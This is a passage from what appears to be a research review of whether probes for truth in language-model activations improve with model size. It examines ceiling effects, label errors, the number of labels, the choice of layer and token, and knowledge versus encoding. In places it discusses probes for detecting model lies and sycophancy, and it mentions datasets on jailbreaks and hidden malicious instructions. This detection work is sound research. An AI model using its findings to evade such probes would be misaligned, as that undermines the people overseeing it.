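Half of these datasets were therefore close to the ceiling after 32 examples, on a model of only 7 billion parameters. Wu and Wei found that others ran out of labels before the probe stopped improving, although an appendix describes the curves as flattening first. If the probe is still improving, more labels might change the gap between a small model and a large one. A dataset where the probe has flattened below the ceiling may still be useful for comparing models.

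The survey doesn't show how common these problems are in research on truth because, judging by their names, none of its 26 datasets is a collection of true and false statements. Most concern harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, or malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. One dataset on deception and one on sycophancy are the closest to the topic.

Datasets of true and false statements need the same check, and the result can depend on which features the simple classifier uses. In Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Fifty-four is larger than ninety-one" contain the same words but have opposite labels, so counts of single words give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Counts of neighbouring word pairs are more informative because a pair such as "than fifty" shows that the second number is in the fifties. A classifier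 can combine this with the other words to predict many of the labels.

Some cues also remained in Wu and Wei's truth dataset. They removed facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, but left those with similar spellings, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi". A classifier that reads one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the test statements about given names and 0.61 on those about subclasses. The probes were trained on other relations, so they may not have learned to use these cues. If they did, the cues probably raised scores most for the smallest models, which would make the trend look flatter.

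Cues in the wording can also produce a flat curve well below the ceiling. If word counts alone give an AUROC of 0.85, probes might score about 0.85 on models of every size just by using those cues. The curve would then look like a plateau in truth encoding, even though the probes had measured differences in wording.

### A flat result near the maximum

The belief test in *Telling FIBS* probably shows a ceiling effect. *Telling FIBS* asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ten times each, without pressure. It kept a question only if the model gave the same answer every time, and treated that answer as the model's belief. It then added a hint from a supposed answer key to make the model switch. For each question, it repeated this prompt up to 16 times to collect one answer that matched the belief and one that didn't.

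The probes had to tell these two answers apart. Neither answer mentioned the key, and the researchers removed the model's written reasoning. After each answer, they added a follow-up question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and compared each probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the task was easy even without a probe. A baseline using only the probabilities the model gave to admitting or denying the influence scored near the maximum. So did the best-documented probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens.

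The small number of questions makes any remaining improvement harder to see. Each model had between 197 and 601 questions, depending on how many met the conditions. At an AUROC of 0.99, the standard error would be roughly 0.003 to 0.005, so halving the probe error from 0.010 to 0.005 would raise the score by about as much as the noise in a single measurement.

Requiring ten identical answers probably makes the test easier, since it removes questions the model was unsure about. It also gives each model a different set of questions. A harder set might show the larger models improving or declining, and the current scores are compatible with either.

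### A flat result well below the maximum

The trend in *DRIFT* needs a different explanation. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, to predict from one intermediate layer whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

They compared post-trained Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 14B and 32B on two datasets. WebQuestions has about 6,000 short factual questions based on Google search suggestions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and many of the questions require several steps of reasoning. The detector had the following AUROCs on the 7B model.

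| Dataset | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.822 | 0.871 |

From 7B to 32B, AUROC rose on MMLU-Pro but stayed about the same on WebQuestions. A ceiling at 1 can't explain this difference, because the detector started at almost the same level on both datasets and had an error of at least 0.12 on each. If its error on WebQuestions had fallen as fast as the truth error does in Qwen2.5, its AUROC with the answer included would have risen from 0.877 to about 0.910.

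Sampling noise could hide part of such a rise. If a fifth of the WebQuestions examples were in the test set, the standard error would be about 0.012 for each model and 0.016 for the difference between two models. The expected rise of 0.033 is about twice the standard error of the difference, so the flat line is moderate evidence against improvement at that rate but weak evidence against slower improvement.

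Wrong labels could also create a ceiling well below 1. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that an answer marked incorrect may be acceptable if the question is ambiguous or has several valid answers. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the formula for balanced classes would give a true error of about 0.029 for an observed error of 0.123, and halving that true error would raise the observed AUROC by only 0.01. The formula is a rough guide here because the 7B model answered only 37% of the questions correctly. A ceiling this low would require many wrong labels, and the share could differ between the three models because each gave its own answers.

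The kinds of mistakes a model makes may also change with its size. Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that their detector can detect mistakes caused by missing knowledge, but not those caused by learned falsehoods or faulty reasoning. If scaling reduces gaps in knowledge faster than it reduces learned falsehoods, the detector will miss a greater share of the remaining mistakes. The signal could then become clearer for each kind of question while the overall AUROC stays the same.

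The flat line is weak evidence about truth encoding because most of the score doesn't depend on the answer. On WebQuestions, the detector reached 0.840 before the model answered, and seeing the answer added only 0.037. The detector must therefore rely largely on signs that the model is likely to know the answer or that the question is difficult.

Bhatnagar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models give stronger signals on both datasets, partly because a second measure improved on both, by 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro. This measure averages the accuracy of the answers that remain as the detector rejects more and more of the least confident ones. A model that answers more questions correctly would score higher even if the detector rejected answers at random.

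## Can the choice of probe create a plateau or a reversal?

The choice of probe can create both a plateau and a reversal. Models differ in how many labels a probe needs and in where their activations show truth most clearly, so comparing them with the same number of labels, layer number and token position can be unfair. The best evidence concerns the number of labels. With about 1,000 labels, the all-layer probe used by Wu and Wei does worse on Qwen2.5-7B than on the 3B model, even though the fitted error floor is lower at 7B. Layer and token position could have similar effects, but few researchers have varied them across model sizes.

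### Too few labels

Wu and Wei trained each probe with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million. They describe how the error falls with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · D₀ / (D + D₀),

where E(N) is the error floor that the size law gives for a model with N parameters, D is the number of labels, and 0.5 is the error of guessing. D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half the distance from guessing to the floor. With nine times that many labels, a tenth of the distance remains.

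The table shows the errors this formula gives for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, using the D₀ Wu and Wei fitted to each model. The last column gives D₀ for their last-token probe.

| Model | D₀, all-layer | Error, 1,000 labels | Error, 10,000 labels | Error, 1 million labels | D₀, last-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.174 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 395 |
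| 3B | 975 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.116 | 127 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 99 |
| 14B | 846 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.083 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 63 |
| 72B | 243 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.058 | 15 |

At 1,000 labels, the error for the 3B model is 0.115 + 0.385 × 975 / 1,975, or about 0.31. For the 7B model it is 0.095 + 0.405 × 2,132 / 3,132, or about 0.37. The probe's error has fallen half of the way to its floor on the 3B model but only a third of the way on the 7B model. The 7B model has the lower error only beyond about 21,000 labels, where the two curves cross. Using 1,000 labels also produces a false plateau, since the 1.5B and 7B models have nearly equal errors at that point.

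These errors are calculated from fitted constants, but the measured curves show the same kind of reversal. To reach an error of 0.20, the all-layer probe needed about 3,100 labels on the 3B model, 6,200 on the 7B, 2,100 on the 14B and 4,700 on the 32B. To reach 0.10, it needed 17,000 labels on the 14B model but only 9,900 on the 32B, which reversed the order of those two models. The number of labels doesn't explain every reversal, because in one pair of neighbouring sizes the larger model is still slightly worse with a million labels.

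The last-token probe doesn't show the reversal between 3B and 7B. Its error falls more gradually as labels are added, so Wu and Wei replace the final fraction in the formula with 1 / (1 + (D/D₀)^0.61). At 1,000 labels, the 3B model has 22% of the distance to its error floor left, and the 7B model has 20%. The 7B model therefore has a lower floor and has covered slightly more of the distance to it.

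Over a wide range of model sizes, a shortage of labels usually exaggerates the benefit of scale. In the table, AUROC rises by 0.32 from the smallest model to the largest with 1,000 labels, but by only 0.12 with a million. Truth must be much easier to learn from the larger model's activations, because D₀ falls from 8,177 to 243 over the same range, even though wider activations and more layers increase the all-layer probe's weights from 21,504 at 0.5B to 655,360 at 72B.

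Using a fixed number of labels can also distort comparisons between model families. At 8 billion parameters, D₀ is about 140 for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. Their error floors differ by about 0.04, but at 1,000 labels the formula gives errors of 0.11 and 0.32, a gap about five times as large.

Many truth datasets are small enough for this to matter. Poulis and colleagues trained their probes on 700 to 1,400 statements, and Marks and Tegmark trained theirs on about 1,200 when they used city locations alone. Both teams probed a single token and used easier statements than Wu and Wei did, so their probes probably needed fewer labels. The risk is greater for a probe that reads many layers and is trained on only about a thousand examples.

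### Reading the wrong layer

To find the best layer, Wu and Wei trained a separate last-token probe on every layer of each Qwen2.5 model, with 100,000 labels.

| Model | Best layer | Position of best layer | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
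| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

Reading the last layer lowers AUROC much more for the smallest model than for the largest, so a study that always used the last layer would exaggerate the AUROC gain between them by 0.066. The effect is much smaller on a log scale, because using the last layer raises the error by about 30% in both models. The last-token probe's error is roughly 0.26 at 0.5B and 0.06 at 72B before that increase, and the slope between them barely changes.

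Probing the same layer number in every model is more likely to mislead, because that layer is at a different relative depth in models with different numbers of layers. The error in the first layer was between 0.40 and 0.48 at every model size, so probing too early in a deep model could make it look worse than a small one.

Choosing the best layer from a fixed list can cause the same problem. For their nonlinear probe, Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. This list covers the second half of an 8B Llama model well, since that model has 32 layers. The 70B model has 80, and the list includes nothing between 35% and about 90% of the way through. If the best layers are at the same relative depth as in Qwen2.5, the list missed them at 70B but not at 8B. This might have contributed to the faster decline that Haller and colleagues found at 70B on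 unfamiliar wording. But Marks and Tegmark found that truth was already clear at layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, so layer 28 of 80 may be late enough. Testing all 80 layers would show whether the list missed the best ones.

Haller and colleagues also chose each model's layer using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones. The layer that is best for familiar wording isn't necessarily the most robust to typos or translation.

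A probe can score well on its training topic but fail to transfer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other plain city statements. On negated ones, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips when a statement contains "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general truth direction explained about 10%. The two directions explained equal shares by layer 12, and the general direction was stronger after that.

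A false reversal on negated statements could therefore arise if this change happens later in a larger model. A probe at layer 10 of a small and a large model, or even at the same relative depth in each, might read the small model after the change and the large one before it. Poulis and colleagues tested only models from 2B to 9B, so it isn't known how the timing changes at larger sizes. They also found that no single layer was best for all their tasks, since truth became readable at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts.

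One solution is to choose the layer by its average transfer across several kinds of statement, as Ying and colleagues did. They selected the type of probe and the way of combining tokens on a 70B Llama model, then used both for the other models, reselecting only the layer. This could give the 70B model an advantage, but that is unlikely to explain why transfer to sycophantic answers was flat from 8B to 70B in the base models, because it would make transfer appear to improve with scale.

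### Reading the wrong token

Marks and Tegmark chose their token position by testing which activations affect a model's verdict. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a true statement and saved its activations. They then ran it on a matching false statement, replaced one activation with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the verdict moved towards TRUE.

In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, the activation at the final punctuation carried information about the whole statement for both city locations and Spanish translations. In the 70B model, it did so for city locations but not for translations. A probe that always reads the final punctuation could therefore score lower on translations at 70B because the information is elsewhere.

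Nobody seems to have tested this by probing the 70B model at several positions. Any loss must be small for probes trained on number comparisons, since they still transferred well to translations at 70B. It could matter for other probes, including the mass-mean probe whose poor transfer at 70B remains unexplained.

Wu and Wei ran the closest test across sizes, comparing the last token with a learned weighting of the last 64 positions. The table shows how much the weighting reduced the error. Negative numbers mean the last token was better.

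| Qwen2.5 model | 100 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −0.028 | 0.046 |
| 7B | −0.057 | 0.040 |
| 32B | −0.065 | 0.025 |

With 10,000 labels, probing only the last token lowered performance less in the larger models. If larger models increasingly moved truth information away from the position being read, the drop would grow with scale instead. At 32B, the drop shrank to 0.008 with a million labels. But Wu and Wei's last token belongs to the chat format and comes after the statement, so the result may not apply to probes that read the full stop in plain text. The test also stopped at 32B and used only short affirmative facts.

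Studies of other tasks suggest that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) removed tokens' activations at one layer at a time and measured how well the model still answered questions. In later layers of GPT-2, full stops and question marks were enough to preserve performance, and removing them caused a large drop. In Gemma, they were enough at only three layers, and they were not both necessary and sufficient at any layer.

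Moving a probe by one token can change the measured gap between two models. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was wrong. On one dataset, AUROC at the last generated token was 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3-8B. At the token before it, the scores were 0.73 and 0.75, so the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02. Probing the last token of the exact answer usually worked better than probing either of these positions. By contrast, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends at three token positions in 12 models of various sizes, again for the models' own answers.

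The token position also has to match between training and testing. Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction fitted at the last token worked less well when they applied it to every token and kept the highest score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad saw a similar drop in probes trained on the last token. They argue for probing the place where a statement becomes true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Their probe learns which tokens are informative and held up better when given the whole sentence. They averaged this comparison over models from about 3B to 14B, so it doesn't show whether the best position changes with model size.

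### Larger and nonlinear probes

A linear probe could show a plateau if larger models kept improving but encoded truth in a way that no flat boundary could separate true statements from false ones. A nonlinear probe should then improve on the linear probe by more in larger models. Wu and Wei tested this on 13 base models from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3, using a million labels. They replaced the linear probe with a neural network with one hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units. On average, AUROC changed by −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001, respectively.

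These results don't support the idea that truth becomes nonlinear as models grow. If a family that seemed to plateau gave the same results, nonlinearity would be a poor explanation for the plateau. There could still be small effects that the average doesn't show, because individual models varied by about 0.01. At 72B, where the last-token probe's error is about 0.06, a gain of 0.01 would remove a sixth of the remaining error. The networks also read only one layer, so they couldn't detect a signal that depends on several layers together.

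The all-layer probe has more weights than the last-token probe but is still linear. With a million labels, reading every layer raised AUROC by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. This flattens the trend with scale, lowering α from 0.28 with the last-token probe to 0.22 with the all-layer probe. The all-layer probe had the flatter slope in 22 of the 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families. Larger models may therefore seem to encode truth better partly because small models spread the same information over more layers or tokens.

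The penalty on the probe's weights can also affect models unequally. If one model's activations are twice as large as another's, its probe needs weights half as large to give the same scores, so its penalty term is a quarter the size. A fixed penalty therefore restricts the probe more on the model with smaller activations. Wu and Wei avoid this by rescaling the activations and choosing among eight penalty strengths. The choice of penalty strength can affect conclusions, as it did for sycophantic answers in Qwen2.5.

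A flexible probe may also memorise words in the training data instead of reading truth from the model. Control tasks measure this by giving each word an arbitrary label and testing how well the probe learns those labels. If a probe does well on both the truth task and the control task, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model encodes truth. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their minimal pairs and separate test relations make it harder for a probe to succeed by memorising words.

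### Controls for a claimed reversal

A plateau, or a decline from a smaller model to a larger one, is more convincing if it persists when the probe changes.

| Check on both models | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|
| Increase the number of labels until the error stops falling | The order changes, or the larger model is still improving |
| Test every layer and choose the best for each model on separate data | The gap disappears at the best layers |
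| Read the last word, the final punctuation and a learned mixture of positions | The larger model catches up at another position |
| Rescale the activations and choose the penalty separately for each model | The gap depends on the penalty |
| Try another linear method and a small nonlinear probe | Only one type of probe shows the decline |
| Report AUROC as well as accuracy | Accuracy falls but AUROC doesn't, so the boundary is the problem |
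| For transfer, also train a probe on the new kind of statement | This probe declines too, so the loss isn't specific to transfer |
| Train the probe on arbitrary labels | The smaller model's advantage is just as large with arbitrary labels |
| Repeat the training with different random samples | The gap is no larger than the variation between samples |

Most of these checks can reuse one set of saved activations. For a ten-token statement, all the activations of Qwen2.5-72B take about 13 megabytes at 16 bits per number, so 2,000 statements need about 26 gigabytes. Finding the error floor is harder because it may require many more labelled statements. On Wu and Wei's facts, the all-layer probe needed about 2,900 labels to reach an error of 0.10, even with the 72B model.

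## Does lower probe error mean better truth encoding or more knowledge?

Lower probe error could mean better truth encoding or more knowledge. A probe can't read the truth of a fact the model never learned, so error on obscure facts will fall as models learn more of them, even if they encode the truth of each known fact no better than before. The size law for Qwen2.5 comes from facts about both famous and obscure subjects, and growing knowledge alone could produce the whole fall in error. Growing knowledge less easily explains why probes on larger models need so few labels, or why they transfer better between very easy statements.

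### How knowledge alone could lower the error

Suppose a model recognises a share *k* of the test statements, meaning that it has learned the relevant fact and its activations reflect whether the statement matches that fact. Suppose also that the probe perfectly separates the true statements in this share from the false ones, and gives all other statements the same score, below the recognised true statements and above the recognised false ones.

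The probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one correctly if the model recognises at least one of them. If the model recognises neither, which happens with probability (1 − k)², the scores tie and count as wrong half the time. So

probe error = (1 − k)² / 2.

The error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model corresponds to a *k* of 0.40, and the error of 0.056 on the largest corresponds to about 0.67. To account for this change, the share of unrecognised statements would need to fall by only about 7% with each doubling in model size.

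This is an illustration, not an estimate of what the models know. It treats knowledge as all or nothing, and assumes that a model recognises true and false statements equally often and that the probe gives unrecognised statements a middling score. If the probe instead gave each unrecognised statement the score of a known truth or a known falsehood at random, the error would be (1 − k)/2, and *k* would have to be much higher to produce the same error.

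Better encoding could produce the same errors with no change in knowledge. Suppose *k* is 0.67 in both models, but the smaller model's scores are noisy and form bell curves of equal width for recognised true, recognised false and unrecognised statements. The last column shows the error expected under each explanation when the probe compares only the two statements within a minimal pair, assuming the model recognises both or neither.

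| What changes from 0.5B to 72B | Size of the change | Error within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, with middling scores for unrecognised statements | *k* rises from 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.17 |
| Knowledge, with random high or low scores for them | *k* rises from 0.64 to 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.06 |
| Encoding, with *k* constant at 0.67 | AUROC on recognised facts rises from 0.94 to almost 1 | 0.21 to 0.17 |

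All three explanations fit the published errors at the two ends of the Qwen2.5 range. Real scores are messier than this, but measuring the error within pairs would help narrow down the explanations.

### Facts that a small model judged correctly

Wu and Wei tried to hold knowledge constant in their sycophancy dataset. In each example, a user states a claim and the assistant agrees using the same fixed reply, so the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. This dataset differs from the sycophantic lies on which transfer failed because the model being probed doesn't choose the reply.

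They kept a fact from their truth dataset only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the smallest model, answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. They expected larger models to know these facts too.

Probe error on the kept facts still fell with model size, and faster than on the full truth dataset. Each doubling in size multiplied error by 0.75 on the kept facts, compared with 0.86 on the full dataset. The fitted curve for the kept facts falls from about 0.15 at 0.5B parameters to 0.02 at 72B. If every model knew every kept fact, better encoding would explain the whole drop.

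However, the filter is weak evidence of knowledge. Only about 12% of pairs passed it (71,708 of 575,922). A judge that answered by coin toss would pass 25%, and one that said "yes" to a random 85% of statements would pass about 13%. Wu and Wei appear to have screened every pair, because they write that they asked the judge about each seed statement, and the seeds are the pairs in the truth dataset. The pass rate would exceed 25% only if they had screened fewer than half of the pairs.

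A judge can also have a low pass rate without guessing. If it nearly always says "yes", it will fail most pairs, including many whose facts it knows. Guessing could be estimated by counting the pairs that produced the reverse pattern, "no" to the true statement and "yes" to the false one, because independent guessing produces both patterns equally often. If 12% of pairs passed and 2% were reversed, about five in six of the passing pairs would reflect something better than luck. Wu and Wei don't report how many pairs were reversed.

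A model can also judge some of the kept pairs correctly without knowing the fact. In one, A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs either to the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam or to the National Socialist German Workers' Party, and the name alone makes the second unlikely. In another, the false claim is that the Kentucky State Fair operates the ship HMCS Windflower. Larger models may just be better at guessing this way.

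The filter probably favours the smallest model, since it removes pairs that a close relative of that model got wrong. This should flatten the trend, so the steep fall in probe error is some evidence for better encoding. If knowledge alone explained the fall, *k* would have to rise from about 0.45 to 0.80 on facts that the smallest model supposedly knew. That remains possible because the filter is so weak.

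### Changes that knowledge explains less well

In the simple model, labels on unrecognised statements give the probe no useful information. They multiply the difference between the class averages by *k* but leave the noise unchanged, so a mass-mean probe needs about 1/k² times as many labels to find the direction equally well. If *k* rose from 0.40 to 0.67, the number of labels needed would fall by a factor of 2.8.

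The measured drop is far larger than 2.8-fold. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the number of labels needed to get halfway to the error floor fell 34-fold with the all-layer probe and almost 120-fold with the last-token probe. The factor of 2.8 is only a rough guide because neither is a mass-mean probe, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that truth stands out more clearly from everything else in the larger models' activations.

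Part of this could still be due to knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact firmly may give a stronger truth signal than one that has barely learned it. The larger models could have a better general way of encoding truth, or they could have learned each fact more firmly.

Unknown facts may also explain an odd result from Bao and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on MMLU questions generally did worse on other MMLU questions than probes trained on simple facts did. If the model didn't know many of the MMLU answers, the labels on those questions would have been close to noise for the probe.

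Comparing a model before and after post-training holds its size constant. If knowledge alone explained the benefit of post-training in OLMo-3 7B, *k* would have to rise from 0.53 to 0.56, meaning the model would have to learn about 19,000 more of the facts in the truth dataset. Most of the benefit came from training on example answers, which is unlikely to teach a model that many obscure facts, so the model probably got better at processing the statement.

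### How encoding can lag behind knowledge

A model can learn facts some time before a linear probe can read truth from its activations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* with a one-layer transformer trained on artificial four-token texts: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of the texts, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British", and both were random in the rest.

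Once the model has learned the facts, it can predict the second attribute with confidence, but doing so leads to high loss in the 1% of texts with random attributes. If the first attribute is wrong, the second will probably be wrong too, and the model should spread its probability across the possible attributes. When there are many of these, the average reduction in prediction loss from using the first attribute this way is the entropy of the true-or-false variable. That is 1 bit per text when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

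The model learned the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but linear truth encoding appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. In between, the model completed over 99% of the true texts correctly, so a probe would have been a very misleading measure of its knowledge.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. Write e for the vector of a token as input, u for its vector as output, and g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x. With all strengths set to 1, the attention layer retrieves

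−e(x) + u(g(x)) for the subject, and e(g⁻¹(y)) − u(y) for the attribute y.

If y is the correct attribute, these two cancel. If not, four separate pieces remain and make the activation longer. At the attribute token, the activation also contains that token's own vector and a position vector, each of length 1, so its squared length is 2 in a true text. In a false text it is 3, because attention averages over two tokens and each of the four remaining pieces therefore adds a quarter.

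The model then divides the activation by its length. The position component becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, in true texts and 1/√3, or 0.58, in false ones. A linear probe can therefore separate true from false texts with a threshold between these values. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without this division, no linear boundary separates them in the simplified model.

The cancellation requires the model to know the fact, but knowing it isn't enough. During training, the link from subject to attribute formed first, then the subtractions, and finally the link from the attribute back to the subject. Truth encoding can therefore keep improving after a model has stopped learning new facts. Transformers with several layers, trained on English sentences about one relation at a time, also went through two phases, first learning the facts and then encoding truth.

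The lag was less distinct in a real language model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, on strings of four statements, the first three either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the first three were true. The last column shows the AUROC that the simple formula gives if *k* equals the share of correct completions.

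| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | AUROC if only knowledge limited the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.759 | 0.96 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.799 | 0.98 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 | 0.99 |

The probe did much worse than the model's knowledge would allow, even though recognising any one of the earlier facts should have been enough. This is consistent with a lag, but the model may also lose track of the earlier facts, or the probe may be poor. The AUROC was also noisy, dropping to 0.783 at step 130,000. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the probe began to improve before the model had finished learning the facts, and they found no evidence that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia.

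### Probing only what a model knows

The direct way to separate knowledge from encoding is to test each model only on facts it knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 minimal pairs about common facts that the model could complete correctly. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.989 on these pairs, compared with 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly.

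At a constant model size, the choice of facts can change the error from 0.011 to 0.146. With a *k* of 0.32, the simple formula predicts an error of 0.23, so the probe did better than predicted. One reason could be that Vicidomini counted a fact as known only if the answer appeared within eight tokens, which probably misses some knowledge. The two sets of facts also differ in ways other than familiarity, and 45 pairs is a small sample.

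In this model too, a direction learned from affirmative statements failed on negated ones, with an AUROC of only 0.08. A direction learned from both kinds reached 0.95, so missing knowledge didn't cause the failure.

Asking a model questions is also an imperfect way to find out what it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, direct answers were right 51% and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but probes reached 64% and 71%. Keeping only the claims that each model judged correctly would therefore have selected claims almost at random. On science questions, combining GPT-J's answers with its probe gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the answers alone and 88.6% for the probe alone, so each was right on some questions that the other got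 wrong. The study used one prompt template per experiment, and better prompts might have reduced the gap between answers and probes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat "unknown" as a third class. They note that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for encoding it as false. They represented such cases with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and combined the three scores into probabilities. They found that the third class had a signal distinct from both true and false.

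They also found that ordinary probes often classify these statements confidently as true or false. This fits the second version of the simple model, where scores are randomly high or low, better than the first, where they are middling. But invented names are unfamiliar to every model, so a probe may be detecting the strange names rather than missing knowledge about a real place. Scale comparisons depend on real facts that a small model lacks and a large one has. If the three-way probe worked on such facts, researchers could check whether the share of statements it classifies as neither true nor false shrinks as models grow.

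A model can know the relevant facts without having worked out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer could fall to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, even in a domain of known facts. The model may know about each item but fail to keep the count. Improvement on such statements could come from better computation rather than more knowledge or better truth encoding.

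### Which trends survive the objection

| Published trend | Could growing knowledge explain it? |
|---|---|
| Lower error on Wikidata facts in larger models (Wu and Wei) | Yes, possibly all of it |
| Fewer labels needed in larger models (Wu and Wei) | Only a small part, unless larger models also hold facts more firmly |
| Better transfer between simple statements in LLaMA-2 (Marks and Tegmark) | Probably not, since the facts are easy even for the smallest model |
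| Better transfer to negated statements (Bao and colleagues) | Mostly not, since the topics are simple and trained probes can read negated statements |
| Better lie detection in more capable models (Cooney and colleagues) | Mostly not, since each model faced only questions it had answered correctly |
| Faster loss of accuracy on unfamiliar wording at 70B (Haller and colleagues) | Probably not, since the altered statements express the same facts |

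The number comparisons best separate truth encoding from knowledge, because even the 13-billion-parameter model has almost certainly learned that ninety-one is larger than fifty-four. Lie detection separates them less clearly, because more capable models answer more questions correctly and so were tested on a different, probably harder set.

Growing knowledge can also hide a decline in truth encoding. In the simple model with noisy scores, if *k* rises from 0.40 to 0.67 but the probe error stays at 0.18, the AUROC on recognised facts must have fallen from 1 to 0.94. The flat error curve on obscure facts would look like a plateau, even though the larger model encoded the truth of its known facts less clearly.

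## What dataset could measure the trend in the largest models?

To measure the trend in the largest models, a dataset would need statements hard enough that those models still make mistakes, labels that are wrong far less often than the probe is, and a record of the facts each model knows. No published dataset seems to have all three, although several from 2025 and 2026 have some of them. Few people other than the developers could use such a dataset on the largest models, because a probe needs access to a model's activations.

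### How small the error might be

If the Qwen2.5 curve for the all-layer probe continued to a trillion parameters, the error would be 0.147 × 1,000^(−0.216), or about 0.033. The steeper Qwen3.5 curve that Wu and Wei fitted for the last-token probe gives an error of 0.028 at 34.7 billion parameters and would reach about 0.006 at a trillion.

Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. A trillion-parameter model would be 14 times the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model and more than 100 times the size of the largest base model used for the Qwen3.5 curve. The estimates also depend heavily on the model family. With the all-layer probe, those from the five families' curves range from 0.008 (Qwen3.5) to 0.052 (Ministral-3). A mixture-of-experts model might also do worse than its total size suggests. If one with a trillion parameters performed like an ordinary model with 37% as many, as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B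 roughly did, the estimates of 0.033 and 0.006 would rise to about 0.041 and 0.009.

The estimates are still useful for deciding how accurate the labels must be. Without an independent estimate of the label errors, nobody could tell whether the models really level off at 0.02 or 2% of the labels are wrong.

The table shows the largest permitted share of wrong labels if they may add at most a tenth to the measured error. The last column shows how many randomly chosen labels checkers would have to examine, finding none wrong, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. That number is about 3 divided by the permitted share.

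| True probe error at 1 trillion | Fall in error from 500 billion | Most wrong labels allowed | Statements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 (Qwen3.5 curve) | 0.002 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| 0.033 (Qwen2.5 curve) | 0.005 | 0.33% | 900 |
| 0.10 (harder statements, Qwen2.5 slope) | 0.016 | 1% | 300 |

Harder statements make the trend much easier to measure, but their labels are often worse. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP, a set of expert multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A language model flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks found a similar rate, so about 30% of the labels may be unreliable.

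Checking labels with the largest model under study would bias the result. If researchers removed every statement on which that model disagreed with the label, they would lower its error without learning anything about how it encodes truth.

### Wikidata facts as a worked case

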